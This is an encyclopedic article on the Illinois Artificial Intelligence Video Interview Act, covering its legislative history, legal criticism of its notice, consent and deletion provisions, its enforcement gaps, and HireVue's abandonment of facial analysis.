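# The Illinois Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act: reception, enforcement gaps and criticism

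## What the Act requires and how it was passed

The Illinois Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act (820 ILCS 42, hereafter the Act) is a state employment law on the use of artificial intelligence (AI) to assess job applicants from their recorded interviews. The legislature passed it in 2019 as House Bill 2557, Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 9 August that year, and it took effect on 1 January 2020. *A backlash emerges over automated interviewing*, a trade-press report that TechTarget published between the signing and the effective date, described it as possibly the first US law on AI in video interviews. Employers must tell applicants that AI may assess them, explain how it works and obtain their consent. The Act specifies no penalty or enforcing agency and gives applicants no right to sue, and most later debate about the Act raises this gap.

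### Recorded interviews in 2019

In a recorded video interview, the applicant films answers to set questions with no interviewer present. Kammerer's 2022 Iowa Law Review note, *Hired by a Robot*, calls this format "asynchronous" and describes software that evaluates candidates from their voices, faces and other non-verbal gestures. According to TechTarget, an employer and its vendor first trained an algorithm on the attributes of people who already performed well in a particular role. The software then analysed each new applicant's choice of words, tone of voice and "microexpressions", facial movements that last a fraction of a second. The law firm Epstein Becker Green's *Companies Using Video Interviews Beware* adds eye contact and speed of response. Scoring people on their facial movements is facial analysis, which differs from facial recognition, the identification of people by their faces.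 Employers used the results to sort candidates. Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) names HireVue, a Utah company, as one of the leading vendors. Delta Air Lines used HireVue's platform to hire flight attendants. People were still involved in the process, but the software could narrow thousands of applicants to those it rated most likely to succeed.

### The duties on employers

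The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act* applies to employers that ask applicants to record video interviews, use AI to analyse the videos and are filling positions based in Illinois. The applicant and the employer's head office can be elsewhere.

An employer must do three things before asking applicants for a video. It must tell each applicant that it may use AI to analyse the interview and help judge the applicant's fitness for the job, explain how the AI works and which general types of characteristics it uses to evaluate people, and get the applicant's consent to be evaluated by the program as described. The employer may not use AI to evaluate anyone who has not consented. The wording of these duties has not changed since 2020; the codified section, the Illinois General Assembly's *Disclosure of the use of artificial intelligence analysis*, lists only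 the original 2019 law as its source.

The Act also allows an employer to share the video only with people whose expertise or technology is necessary to evaluate the applicant. If an applicant asks for deletion, the employer has 30 days to delete the interview and to instruct everyone who received a copy to do the same, including any backups. Those recipients must comply, and this is the Act's only requirement for anyone other than the employer. The notice that employers must give applicants does not have to mention the right to deletion.

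### From a DePaul classroom to the House floor

The bill began in a graduate data analytics class at DePaul University in Chicago, where students learned how facial expressions could inform automated hiring decisions. One student was Jaime Andrade Jr., a Democratic state representative from Chicago who chaired the House committee on cybersecurity, data analytics and information technology. The subject was new to him. He discussed it with a professor, researched it himself and concluded, as he told TechTarget, that people had a right to know about the practice, but he did not favour a ban. He filed House Bill 2557 on 13 February 2019, and the House Labor and Commerce Committee approved it on 6 March by 25 votes to none, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for HB 2557* (2019).

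The full House debated the bill on 27 March. In the official record, the Illinois House of Representatives' *Transcription Debate* (2019), Andrade explained the practice to colleagues, most of whom had not heard of it. He said that companies emailed applicants a few questions, and that the applicants who sent back videos did not know software was judging their movements. He cited an unnamed hotel that had received 48,000 applications and rejected 28,000 of them based on a three-minute video. He also said that the software used 500,000 data points and that the result had "nothing to do with the answers". That last claim was too strong, since the systems of the time also analysed what applicants said.

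Several members wanted assurance that the bill would do very little. Representative Wheeler described it as a notification mandate, and Andrade agreed, summarizing it as "Transparency." Representative Batinick asked whether an employer could keep using the software to weed out candidates as long as it notified them, and whether the notice could be verbal. Andrade confirmed this. He had already said, to put the legislative intent on record, that he did not want to create paperwork, and he later told Wheeler that written, verbal or electronic notice would be enough.

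The bill before the House did not match that description. The *Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act*, as the House passed it that day, required employers to notify each applicant "in writing", supply an information sheet and obtain written consent. An email would presumably have met those terms, but a spoken notice would not have, whatever the sponsor intended. Nobody on the floor pointed out the discrepancy.

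### The objections of Flowers and Williams

Representative Mary Flowers, also a Chicago Democrat, attacked the bill from the other side. Andrade had explained that vendors built their data points from recordings of a company's model employees. Flowers asked who those employees were. She argued that if none were African American or Hispanic, everyone knew who would get the job and who would not. She said that she would never receive a notice, because she did not fit the model, and that she could not sue, because the employer would attribute the decision to the software rather than to its own bias.

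Flowers was partly mistaken. The bill required employers to notify every applicant before the interview, so she would have been told. Federal employment law also already allowed claims over adverse impact, meaning a markedly lower selection rate for one protected group than for another, whether or not anyone intended it. Her complaint still had some merit. After the interview, the bill required the employer to limit sharing of the video and to erase it once hiring ended, but not to tell the applicant anything about the result. An applicant rejected by the software would know that AI might have played a part, but would not learn the score, the reason for it or how other groups had fared, which is the kind of evidence a discrimination claim would need.

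Andrade said he agreed with her about the danger. He argued that employers were already using the software without telling anyone, and that his bill neither legalised the practice nor permitted racial discrimination. He pointed to a second bill of his, then on hold while the legislature prepared a larger ethics package, which would have barred employers from using data analytics to infer an applicant's race or neighbourhood. With the present bill, he said, he was "just wanting to take baby steps".

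Flowers called it a giant step. She argued that by regulating the software so lightly, the legislature would relieve companies of any need to include other groups in their models: "You're giving them a way out." Employers would only have to say that they were complying with the law, and the law was "make a telephone call". Andrade and Flowers were partly addressing different questions. Andrade was right about the text, which had no clause protecting employers from discrimination claims if they had given notice. Flowers was predicting how companies would behave once they could say they had followed a statute. Her remark about the telephone call relied on Andrade's assurance that notice could be verbal. It described the final Act fairly well, but not the bill the House was about to vote on.

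Representative Williams asked whether the bill restricted what companies could do with the 500,000 data points. Andrade answered that it only gave notice of an existing practice. Williams then urged members, whenever they legislated on technology, to ask what data a company collected and whether it sold, shared or combined that data for other purposes. She said a large company might well use the software for screening but could also make money by selling the information. In his closing remarks, Andrade cited the bill's limit on sharing applicants' videos. That limit does not mention the scores or measurements that software derives from the videos, which Williams had asked about.

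The House then passed the bill by 101 votes to 3, with 4 members voting present (neither yes nor no). Flowers, Ammons and Buckner voted against it, and Kalish, Mayfield, Ramirez and Thapedi voted present, according to the roll call in the Illinois House of Representatives' *House Journal* (2019).

### What the Senate changed

The House made no substantive changes to the bill. The version Andrade introduced, which the Illinois General Assembly printed under the same title, differs from the House-passed version only by a missing "of" in a heading. All the substantive changes came in a single Senate amendment, which Senator Iris Martinez, the bill's Senate sponsor, filed on 16 May. *Bill Amendment* (2019), on the legislation-tracking site LegiScan, contains the amendment's line-by-line text.

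| Provision | Introduced and House-passed text | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | In writing; AI may analyse "facial expressions" | No set form; AI may analyse the "video interview" |
| Explanation | An information sheet on the characteristics used | "Information" on the general types of characteristics used |
| Consent | Written | No set form |
| Sharing of videos | Only with people whose expertise is necessary | Also with people whose technology is necessary |
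| Deletion | Automatic, within 30 days of the end of hiring | Within 30 days of a request from the applicant |
| Penalty, enforcing agency or right to sue | None | None |

Most of these edits made the employer's task easier. Because neither notice nor consent has to be in writing, an employer need not keep any document showing that it complied, and an applicant may have no document showing a violation. Because of the words "general types of", the employer does not have to list the specific characteristics that the software measures. Adding "technology" to the sharing clause made it clear that software vendors are permitted recipients.

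The change from "facial expressions" to "video interview" had a more mixed effect. A notice that followed the original wording would have missed software that scored words or tone of voice, while the new wording covers these as well as facial expressions. But applicants no longer learn from the notice that software may be analyzing their faces. They now have to learn this from the employer's explanation, which the employer can word in general terms.

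Of the changes to the bill, the one on deletion has the best-documented origin. TechTarget reports that the House vote brought the bill to the industry's attention and that clients of the Illinois Chamber of Commerce, a business association, then asked the chamber to seek changes. Tyler Diers, the chamber's technology lobbyist, gave two reasons for opposing automatic deletion. Employers would lose the chance to use the interviews internally "to make the software better", and a candidate might want the video to stay in the system for a later application. An option to keep the video would have met the second concern while leaving deletion as the default. The first concern was about the employer's interest, and it shows that companies saw applicants' recordings as material for improving the software as well as for filling a vacancy. The Act requires consent to evaluation but no separate consent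 to that further use.

Ifeoma Ajunwa, then a professor of labour relations and law at Cornell University, had argued for compulsory retention of hiring data so that independent auditors could examine hiring systems. Automatic deletion within 30 days would have destroyed some of that evidence. The amendment left employers free to keep or discard the videos, rather than requiring them to keep the data as she had proposed.

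It is less clear how much of the rest was the chamber's work, because TechTarget ties only the deletion clause to the chamber's request. Removing the written forms at least matched the stated wishes of the bill's sponsor, Andrade, who told the House in March that he wanted no paperwork. According to TechTarget, the chamber became involved only after that. Parker (2019), chief executive of the vendor HireVue, welcomed the bill in *The Artificial Intelligence Video Interviewing Act* eight days before the governor signed it.

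### The final votes

The Senate dealt with the bill in a few minutes on 23 May. According to the Illinois Senate's *Senate Transcript* (2019), members adopted the amendment by voice vote, and Martinez then described the amended bill in one sentence as a requirement to notify applicants and obtain their consent, without mentioning what the amendment had removed. Nobody asked a question, and the bill passed 58 to 0. On 29 May the House accepted the Senate's changes 115 to 0.

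These last two votes gave the Act its reputation for unanimous support. Bloomberg Law's *‘Hiring Robots’ Restrictions Passed by Illinois Legislature* (2019) reported that both chambers had passed the measure without a no vote, which was true of the votes on the two dates it gave. The law firm Alston & Bird's *Illinois House and Senate Pass Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act* also described the passage as unanimous, but mistakenly attributed the Senate's vote to the House. Neither mentions the divided vote in March.

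Because the House has 118 seats, at least four of the seven members who had declined to support the bill in March must have voted for it in May. The opposition had won no concessions in the meantime. The amendment did nothing about biased models or the use of data, and it weakened the duties on notice and deletion. The votes alone do not show why these members changed their minds.

No version of the bill, from Andrade's first draft to the final Act, contained a penalty or a right to sue, so the Senate did not remove either, and the chamber's lobbying cannot explain their absence. Andrade told TechTarget that he expected further legislation, including a right to sue for people who believed that an employer's use of AI had discriminated against them.

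## How lawyers and fairness advocates judged the text

Several people who criticised the Act's wording supported its basic idea, that applicants should know when software is judging them. Jay Stanley, a senior policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), said in Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Eyes on Job Interviews Prompts Law on Disclosure, Data Use* (2019) that transparency was the first thing needed. He had no faith in the technology and called the notion of learning anything from a facial expression "completely without foundation". Sarah Myers West, a researcher at New York University's AI Now Institute, made a practical case for notice in the institute's *Make Your Job Application Robot Proof*, saying that candidates often do not know a system is in use. Ajunwa told TechTarget that she fully supported telling applicants and obtaining their explicit consent.

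Kammerer recommended the Act to other states as a template. She reasoned that applicants who hear nothing about AI may assume that someone at the company will watch the video later. She also listed the Act's gaps and proposed additions to fill them.

### The missing definition

The Act does not define "artificial intelligence" or "artificial intelligence analysis". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Becomes First State to Regulate Employers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a law firm's briefing for employers, lists this first among its unanswered questions. Epstein Becker Green raised the same issue in June 2019, before the governor signed the bill, in a post that also appears on LexBlog as *Companies Using Video Interviewing Beware* (2019).

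The Act does not define artificial intelligence, which matters most for simpler tools. Kammerer uses the Encyclopaedia Britannica's definition, a computer's ability to perform tasks commonly associated with intelligent beings. A program that transcribes an interview and counts how often the applicant uses words from a list the employer typed in arguably meets that definition. But an employer could answer that AI means software that learns from data, which this program does not do. Software trained on the interviews of successful employees, the kind that prompted the bill, would meet either definition.

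The Act also leaves unclear which purposes of analysis it covers. Davis Wright Tremaine thought that it clearly covered software that scores an applicant's positivity, but apparently not software that assesses the interviewer, improves the questions or produces general hiring statistics. This reading is reasonable but not certain. The Act's duties apply to any employer that uses "an artificial intelligence analysis of the applicant-submitted videos", which does not limit the analysis to the applicant's fitness for the job. The Act mentions fitness only later, in the wording of the notice and in the limit on sharing videos. An employer that ran applicants' videos through AI only to improve its questions would fall within the opening words, but would have to send a notice that made little sense.

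### How much explanation is enough

The Act does not say how detailed the employer's explanation of the AI must be. Aaron Rieke, managing director of Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and rights, predicted what vendors' lawyers would do with this freedom. He was speaking to Rebecca Heilweil of the news site Recode, whose article Low (2020) reposted as *Illinois Says You Should Know If AI Is Grading Your Job Interview*. Rieke imagined a lawyer writing that the company used the video's sound, language and images to predict performance from "tens of thousands of factors". A very cautious lawyer, he added, might name a couple of general categories of competency. A notice in this style could read:

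> We use artificial intelligence to analyse the language, sound and images in your video interview and predict your performance in this job from tens of thousands of factors. By clicking "Continue", you agree to this.

A fuller notice, from an invented employer, could read:

> Artificial intelligence will score your recorded interview for this job before any recruiter watches it. The software turns your speech into text and measures your choice of words, speaking speed and pauses. It does not analyse your face. It compares these measurements with those from recordings of 200 current employees whose managers rated them highly in the same job. It then scores your communication, problem-solving and teamwork from 0 to 100. Recruiters watch the interviews with the highest scores. Do you agree to this evaluation?

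| Words of the Act | One-sentence notice | Fuller notice |
|---|---|---|
| AI "may be used to analyze" the interview and "consider the applicant's fitness" | Sufficient | Sufficient |
| Information "explaining how the artificial intelligence works" | Doubtful: gives the inputs and the prediction, but nothing in between | Sufficient on any likely reading |
| "what general types of characteristics it uses" | Doubtful: language, sound and images are types of data | Sufficient: names both the features of speech and the competencies |
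| Consent to evaluation "as described in the information provided" | Covers almost any analysis of the recording | Covers only the speech measurements and the three competencies |

An applicant could argue that the short notice fails because the Illinois General Assembly required an explanation of how the AI works as well as a list of characteristics, and a court should give each phrase some effect. Language, sound and images also describe the recording more than the person in it. The employer would reply that the Senate loosened this part of the bill, which suggests a low standard. If the employer added two competencies, as Rieke's cautious lawyer would, the notice would probably satisfy the characteristics requirement, leaving only the explanation of how the AI works in doubt.

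The consent clause makes a short notice more attractive to employers. Kammerer reads "as described" as a protection for applicants. If an employer says its AI evaluates attitude and honesty but it actually evaluates command of language, the applicant has not consented to the language evaluation. She is right about that case, but a vaguer description obtains broader consent. The employer in this example could not start scoring faces without sending a new notice, whereas an employer with a one-sentence notice could start immediately. The Act gives employers no benefit for accepting narrower consent.

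Some employers could not have written the fuller notice without help. Franklin Wolf, an employment lawyer in Chicago, told Bloomberg Government that the employer does not know which factors the AI is considering. Andrade similarly told TechTarget that only HireVue knew what its software looked for. Yet the Act places the duty to explain on the employer and does not require the vendor to supply the information. Davis Wright Tremaine advised employers to consider how to ensure their vendors' compliance and who would bear the cost of a failure.

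Heilweil quoted HireVue's chief executive, Parker, who wrote that the law entailed "very little, if any, change" because HireVue's platform already followed the transparency and privacy principles of the European Union's data protection regulation. If he was right, the Act added little to what HireVue's applicants could already learn. Heilweil also expected the Act to change little for applicants, but she saw this as a weakness.

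### Consent and the applicant who refuses

Applicants who refuse consent have no right under the Act to another form of assessment. An employer may offer a live interview or ask a recruiter to watch the video, but the Act does not prohibit dropping the application. Rieke doubted that consent would mean much if refusing it left an applicant with "no shot at the job at all".

Ajunwa told TechTarget that the imbalance of power between an applicant and an employer dilutes consent. Her objection also applies to employers that would treat a refusal fairly, because an applicant who wants the job cannot tell how the employer will view one. Unless an employer with a generous alternative tells applicants about it, which the Act does not require, it will still collect consent from people who felt they had no choice.

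In the article that Low reposted, a HireVue spokesperson replied that the hiring company decides whether to offer an alternative, and that alternatives can take candidates more time. The spokesperson conceded Rieke's point in the first part of this reply, since the applicant's choice then depends on the employer's policy.

Kammerer also objected that, although consent must come before the interview, an employer could ask for it only minutes before, when the applicant has no time to read about the software or ask questions. She wrote that if the request is only a box to tick, it resembles agreement to a website's terms of service. She proposed that applicants receive the information a fixed period ahead, such as 48 hours, and be able to consent up to the last minute. This would help applicants understand what they were agreeing to, but it would not help those who already understood and agreed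 because they feared losing the job.

She proposed that employers provide another form of assessment for qualified applicants who refuse, which addresses that fear. Her main concern was disability. Video software may misjudge people whose expressions or speech differ from the norm for neurological or physical reasons. If these applicants can avoid the software only by requesting an accommodation, they must reveal a disability that may have no bearing on the job. They would not have to reveal it if any applicant could decline.

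Refusals could create considerable work for employers. If a tenth of the applicants to the hotel in Andrade's House speech had refused the software, recruiters would have had to spend 240 hours watching 4,800 three-minute videos.

### What falls outside the Act

Rieke called the Act "a pretty light touch on a small part of the hiring process". Employers also use AI to target job advertisements and sort résumés, and the Act covers neither. It requires employers to notify applicants before using AI to analyze their video interviews, but not before using it to reject their résumés.

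The limit to positions "based in" Illinois is also unclear. Heilweil reported that law firms were unsure whether the Act covered jobs in Illinois or interviews that take place there. The wording suggests that the job's location matters, but that is hard to determine for remote work, such as when a Chicago company hires someone who will work from home in Indiana, or the reverse. Davis Wright Tremaine noted the lack of guidance in 2019, before the pandemic made such jobs common. In 2022 Kammerer cited a projection that one worker in six would keep working away from the office at least two days a week.

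The Act has no rule on bias, which was Flowers's main objection in the House. Andrade worried about applicants from cultures in which people smile less or avoid eye contact, and asked TechTarget whether the software would rule them out of customer service jobs. His Act would require an employer to tell these applicants about the software but would still allow the employer to reject them.

The usual reply is that discrimination law already covers the problem. Loren Larsen, HireVue's chief technology officer, said in 2019 that the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission already regulated employers. Epstein Becker Green warned in the LexBlog post that complying with the Act would not protect an employer whose software was legally defective in other ways. Both were correct, but Ajunwa (2021) argued in *Automated Video Interviewing as the New Phrenology* that employment discrimination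 law is inadequate for technologies that control access to jobs. Kammerer wanted the statute to make both vendor and employer liable for discriminatory results, and to require regular reviews of the algorithms and the applicants they select. Making both liable would discourage employers from supplying training data drawn only from a workforce that lacks diversity, and would give vendors a reason to correct the resulting bias.

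Rieke, Davis Wright Tremaine and Kammerer all identified a gap in the right to deletion. Software converts a video into measurements, such as speaking speed, and then into a score, and the vendor may use the results to improve its model. The Act requires the deletion of "interviews" but does not mention the measurements, the score or the improved model. Companies delete the video, Rieke said, but "any learning or improvement to their systems they get to keep". Kammerer would extend the Act's sharing limits and deletion duty to data developed from the video, unless the applicant had separately agreed to a specific further use. She relies on Davis Wright Tremaine's briefing for both this gap and the one on refusal, so the two are not independent readings of the text.

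Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out that, despite the deletion duty, other federal and state rules may require employers to keep hiring records for longer than 30 days. The Act does not specify what an employer should do when an applicant asks it to delete a video that another law requires it to keep.

### Whether an applicant could sue

The Act does not expressly give applicants a private right of action, which is the right to sue when a breach harms them. Andrade expected later legislation to let people sue over discrimination by AI, and Kammerer urged other states to write a clear right to sue into their statutes from the start.

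Illinois courts can sometimes find such a right implied in a statute. The test appears in the Illinois Supreme Court's *Fisher v. Lexington Health Care, Inc* (1999). Two nurses alleged that their employer, a nursing home, harassed them after they cooperated with investigations into a resident's death. The state's Nursing Home Care Act prohibited such retaliation but did not expressly let employees sue over it. The court held that the omission did not settle the matter, and that judges may imply a right to sue if four conditions hold:

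1. The plaintiff belongs to the group that the legislature meant the statute to benefit.
2. The plaintiff's injury is of the kind that the statute aims to prevent.
3. A right to sue is consistent with the statute's purpose.
4. Violations would otherwise have no adequate remedy.

The nurses lost on all but the third. The legislature had written the statute for residents, and the statute already contained many sanctions. Residents could sue, the health department could fine a home or revoke its licence, and retaliation carried a fine of up to $10,000. The court added that it had implied a right only where a statute would be ineffective in practice without one.

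Job applicants have a stronger case than the nurses for an implied right to sue. The Act exists for their benefit, lawsuits by people who received no notice would serve its purpose of transparency, and it contains no sanctions of its own. An employer could argue that discrimination law already protects applicants, as does BIPA where the software measures face geometry. But if an employer secretly scored applicants on their choice of words, and the scores did not disadvantage any protected group, neither law would help them. Without an implied right to sue, the duty to notify them would be unenforceable.

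The second condition is harder to meet. An applicant who never received a notice has suffered the kind of harm that the Act addresses, but may struggle to prove a loss, because a notice would not have won them the job and refusing consent might have ended the application. The Act does not regulate bias, so an applicant who received a notice, consented and then lost the job to a biased score has not suffered that kind of harm.

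Two other Illinois Supreme Court cases reached opposite results on whether a statute gave people a right to sue. According to Lexplug's *Rodgers v. St. Mary's Hosp. of Decatur*, the court implied such a right under a law that required hospitals to keep X-rays. Like the Act, that law imposed a duty about records for the benefit of the person in them. But the plaintiff in *Rodgers* could name a concrete harm, because the missing X-rays had damaged a malpractice claim. Lexplug's *Rice v. Marathon Petroleum Corp* covers a later claim over a leaking underground fuel tank, in which the court applied the *Fisher* test. The court reasoned that the legislature would have used clear and unmistakable language, as it had in other statutes, if it had intended an express right. It found neither an express nor an implied right, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's summary.

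That reasoning would hurt an applicant. Illinois legislators put an express right to sue into BIPA in 2008, so they knew how to write one, but they left it out of the Act eleven years later. An applicant scored without notice has a serious argument for an implied right, but would have to persuade courts that said in *Fisher* they were hesitant to create one.

Davis Wright Tremaine suggested that an applicant might instead bring a tort claim (a civil suit for a wrongful injury), arguing that the employer breached a duty of care set by the Act. This would avoid the *Fisher* test, but the applicant would still have to prove a loss.

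### The record of enforcement

Before the Act took effect, the law firm Sandberg Phoenix compared it with BIPA and urged employers to understand it or risk "a costly class action lawsuit". Web searches up to late 2026 found no lawsuit brought under the Act, no official guidance on its notices and no enforcement action. The searches did not cover court dockets or the separate sites of the Illinois Department of Labor and Attorney General, so they could have missed a small or quickly settled case, but they would probably have found a wave of class actions like those under BIPA.

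State officials have had little power to enforce the Act. The 2021 amendment only requires the Illinois Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity to receive and analyse demographic reports from employers that rely solely on AI to decide who gets an in-person interview. The department's director told the governor and legislature that it had received no such data for the year to November 2022 (Richards, 2023) or the following year (Richards, 2024), and the department's *2024 Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act Report* (2025) gave the same result for the year to November 2024. Perhaps no employer relied solely on AI, or perhaps some did and failed to report, but the Illinois General Assembly gave the department no power to find out. The state's draft rules on AI in employment, described in Hinshaw's *Illinois Adopts AI-in-Employment Regulations*, concern discrimination under House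 Bill 3773 and do not explain what a notice under the Act must contain.

The searches found only one ruling on the Act, in *Deyerler v. HireVue, Inc* (2024), a BIPA case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois. HireVue argued that the Act ruled out BIPA claims over its interview platform because it was the more specific law on AI and applicants' videos. Flowers had predicted in 2019 that the bill would give companies a way out, and HireVue was trying to use it as one. Judge Jeremy Daniel rejected the argument. He found nothing in the Act to suggest that the legislature meant to repeal any part of BIPA or limit the right to sue under it, and held that a company could have duties under both laws. He ruled at an early stage, on HireVue's motion to dismiss, and a federal trial judge's reading of state law does not bind the Illinois courts.

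## HireVue and the end of its facial analysis

HireVue, a leading vendor of the software that Andrade had described to the House, stopped building facial analysis into new assessments in March 2020, within three months of the Act taking effect. The company gave reasons other than the Act for the change, and by then it was also facing a federal complaint and critical press coverage. The Act may therefore not have caused the change, which could otherwise be considered its main achievement.

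### How the assessment worked in 2019

HireVue added AI assessments to its video-interview software in 2014. In the Washington Post report *A face-scanning algorithm increasingly decides whether you deserve the job*, Harwell (2019) counted more than 100 employers using the assessments and more than 700 that had used the interview software. Most customers therefore left the videos to human reviewers, so the Act would not have applied to them. The share of customers using the assessments was still only about 20% in January 2021, according to a figure Parker gave Fortune.

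To build a model for a particular job, HireVue had the employer's current workers in that job take the assessment. They covered "the entire spectrum, from high to low achievers", Larsen told Harwell. HireVue then matched their responses with their performance records, such as how well they had met sales quotas or how quickly they resolved customers' calls. Accounts of software that learned only from top performers, including Andrade's in the House, are therefore incomplete, because finding what sets the best workers apart also requires data on weaker ones. Flowers's objection still applies, because if the workers with the best records came mostly from one group, the model could learn to favour that group's habits of speech and expression.

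A standard assessment lasted 30 minutes, had about six questions and could yield up to 500,000 data points, the figure Andrade had given the House. The software used an applicant's facial movements to estimate, for instance, how excited they seemed about a task or how they would behave around angry customers. Nathan Mondragon, HireVue's chief industrial-organizational psychologist, said facial movements could make up 29% of a score, with the rest based on words and voice.

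The software then rated applicants on traits such as "willingness to learn" and "personal stability" and sorted them into high, medium and low tiers. Employers could still pursue people in the bottom tier, but several told Harwell that they mostly looked at those ranked highest. Hilton executives said the system had cut their average hiring time from six weeks to five days.

Lisa Feldman Barrett, a neuroscientist who had led a review of more than 1,000 papers on facial expression, doubted that the software could interpret what it measured. Her team found that such systems detect facial movements well but are imprecise about their meaning. A scowl may be read as a sign of temper when the person is only concentrating. Larsen replied that human recruiters are worse, since they reject people for their shoes or their looks, and he called their thinking the "ultimate black box". That is a fair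 point about recruiters, but it does not show that facial expressions predict how well someone will do a job.

### Support for the Act

Parker had little reason to oppose the Act, which would hold competitors to rules that HireVue said it already followed. In an August 2019 post, he predicted "very little, if any, change" for customers. He wrote that HireVue and its customers had always told candidates about the assessments, that its software always required consent, and that he was happy to see these practices become law for all vendors. He also called AI-scored video interviews "a subset of a subset" of the AI used in hiring, and wanted candidates to know whenever any of it affected them. Two of his examples, collecting data from social media and running background checks, were things that HireVue did not do, so a broader law would reach other companies' products.

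Explaining how the AI worked was harder than telling applicants it was being used. According to Harwell, HireVue disclosed little about its algorithms, partly to protect trade secrets and partly because it did not always know why the system labelled someone a future top performer. Applicants did not receive their scores, which Larsen called "not relevant". Parker's prediction was still plausible, because the Act requires employers to explain only the general types of characteristics the AI uses.

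### EPIC's complaint to the Federal Trade Commission

On 6 November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group in Washington, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate HireVue. The FTC enforces a federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, and EPIC accuses HireVue of both on its case page, *In re HireVue*.

The alleged deception was HireVue's statement that it did not use facial recognition. The Washington Post's *Rights group files federal complaint against AI-hiring firm HireVue* (2019) reported that HireVue meant its systems did not try to identify people. EPIC used a broader definition, which it attributed to the FTC, covering any technology that analyses facial geometry to predict expression or emotion. HireVue's statement was false only under the broader definition, but either way, an applicant who read it could have wrongly concluded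 that the software ignored faces.

A practice is unfair under the same law if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. EPIC argued that applicants lost privacy and job opportunities, could not opt out of the assessment or meaningfully challenge it, and gained nothing that older evaluation methods could not provide. Citing HireVue, it said facial expressions made up 10% to 30% of the score. It also argued that applicants could not consent to the use of their data when the algorithms were secret, in some cases "even to HireVue itself".

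EPIC wanted the FTC to halt the scoring until HireVue changed its practices, and to make the company publish its algorithms. An FTC spokeswoman confirmed to Bloomberg Law that the agency had received the complaint but would not comment further. EPIC's case page records no investigation, order or settlement. The FTC normally keeps its investigations confidential, so it may have made inquiries that never became public.

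### When and why HireVue dropped facial analysis

*HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, a report by the Society for Human Resource Management, dates the end of HireVue's facial analysis to March 2020. HireVue announced the change on 12 January 2021, saying in its press release that it had removed visual analysis from all "new assessments" early in 2020 (HireVue, 2021).

In its *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), dated 15 December, the auditing firm O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA) reported that HireVue was still removing facial features from existing models as each came up for its annual review. Some applicants may therefore have had their faces scored well after March 2020. If HireVue kept to an annual cycle, it would have removed facial features from the last of these models in about March 2021.

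HireVue said it dropped facial analysis because software had become much better at analysing language, so visual data no longer added much. *Industry leadership* (Zuloaga, 2021), a post by the company's chief data scientist, based this claim on research from early 2020. Zuloaga told Fortune that non-verbal data typically contributed about 0.25% to a model's predictive power, and 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact.

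These numbers are compatible with Mondragon's 29% because they measure different things. His figure was the most that facial movements could count towards a score, while Zuloaga's numbers showed how much non-verbal data improved the accuracy of predictions. She told SHRM that people's words and faces mostly "align closely". If applicants who give enthusiastic answers also tend to smile, a model may count both towards the score but predict almost as well from the answers alone. The facial score could still have hurt an applicant who gave good answers but had unusual expressions, while giving employers almost no extra accuracy.

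As a second reason, Parker told SHRM that the visual components had come to contribute so little that "it wasn't worth the concern it was causing people". Fortune likewise reported that HireVue had acted partly in response to criticism. EPIC (2021) mentioned its own complaint in the headline of its account and noted that the change came a year after the filing. It quoted Parker's remark about public concern but included no statement from HireVue that the complaint itself had prompted the decision.

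### The ORCAA audit

HireVue published ORCAA's audit on the day it announced the end of facial analysis. HireVue had already dropped visual features from new models when ORCAA conducted the audit in April and May 2020, so the audit did not cause that decision.

The audit covered only one use of HireVue's ready-made assessments, hiring people at the start of their careers. These assessments scored recorded answers and games on eight competencies, such as communication and adaptability. Applicants with the highest scores went on to an interview, those with the lowest were rejected, and a human reviewer looked at the rest. ORCAA interviewed HireVue staff and outsiders, including groups that represented minority and neuro-atypical candidates, about how the system could fail them. It also reviewed the company's documents on testing.

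ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". HireVue's main test for adverse impact compares pass rates. If 75% of men and 70% of women pass, the ratio is 0.93, above the 0.8 that US regulators use as a rule of thumb. ORCAA also reported some problems:

- Minority candidates more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know", which the system had been setting aside for human review. HireVue began scoring these answers by algorithm instead.
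- HireVue had compared native with non-native English speakers, but had not yet studied regional accents.
- Some candidates did not understand what the assessment was looking for, four months after the Act began to require an explanation in Illinois.

The audit left out custom assessments, which HireVue built around an employer's own measures of performance. Flowers had objected to this kind of model in the House. ORCAA tested accuracy only by checking whether the software's scores matched those of trained human reviewers or psychometric tests, which does not establish that high scorers do the job better. It also accepted HireVue's word on which fixes the company had made.

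Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* called the audit "highly limited" because ORCAA had neither analysed HireVue's data independently nor evaluated its models directly. Brookings contrasted it with an audit of another vendor, Pymetrics, in which university researchers examined source code and data for seven models. It also accused HireVue of misrepresenting the audit in a press release and of placing it behind a nondisclosure agreement. The texts support the complaint about the press release, since HireVue called the audited case "representative", whereas ORCAA had written that it was "not necessarily common or representative" of the business. Brookings acknowledged that the audit was slightly more transparent than a purely private review.

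### Whether the Act caused the withdrawal

The timing is as consistent with the other pressures on HireVue as it is with the Act. Harwell's report appeared in October 2019, EPIC filed its complaint in November, the Act took effect in January 2020, and HireVue dated its research on visual data to early that year.

The Act probably did not directly cause HireVue to drop facial analysis. It permits facial analysis, and the Senate had removed the words "facial expressions" from the notice. Its duties apply whenever AI analyses a video, and HireVue continued to score applicants' words, so employers using that scoring in Illinois still had to give the same notice and obtain the same consent. The company also made the change for all its new assessments, not only those for jobs in Illinois. Its announcement mentioned the Act only as a law the company supported.

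An indirect effect is more plausible. The Act gave reporters a reason to write about the software, and both Washington Post articles mentioned the Act. From January 2020, notices may have led some Illinois applicants to object to having their faces scored. The coverage or the applicants' objections could have added to the public concern that Parker described. But he spoke of concern about "everything related to AI", and the researchers and advocates who criticised HireVue in 2019 had objections that did not depend on an Illinois notice.

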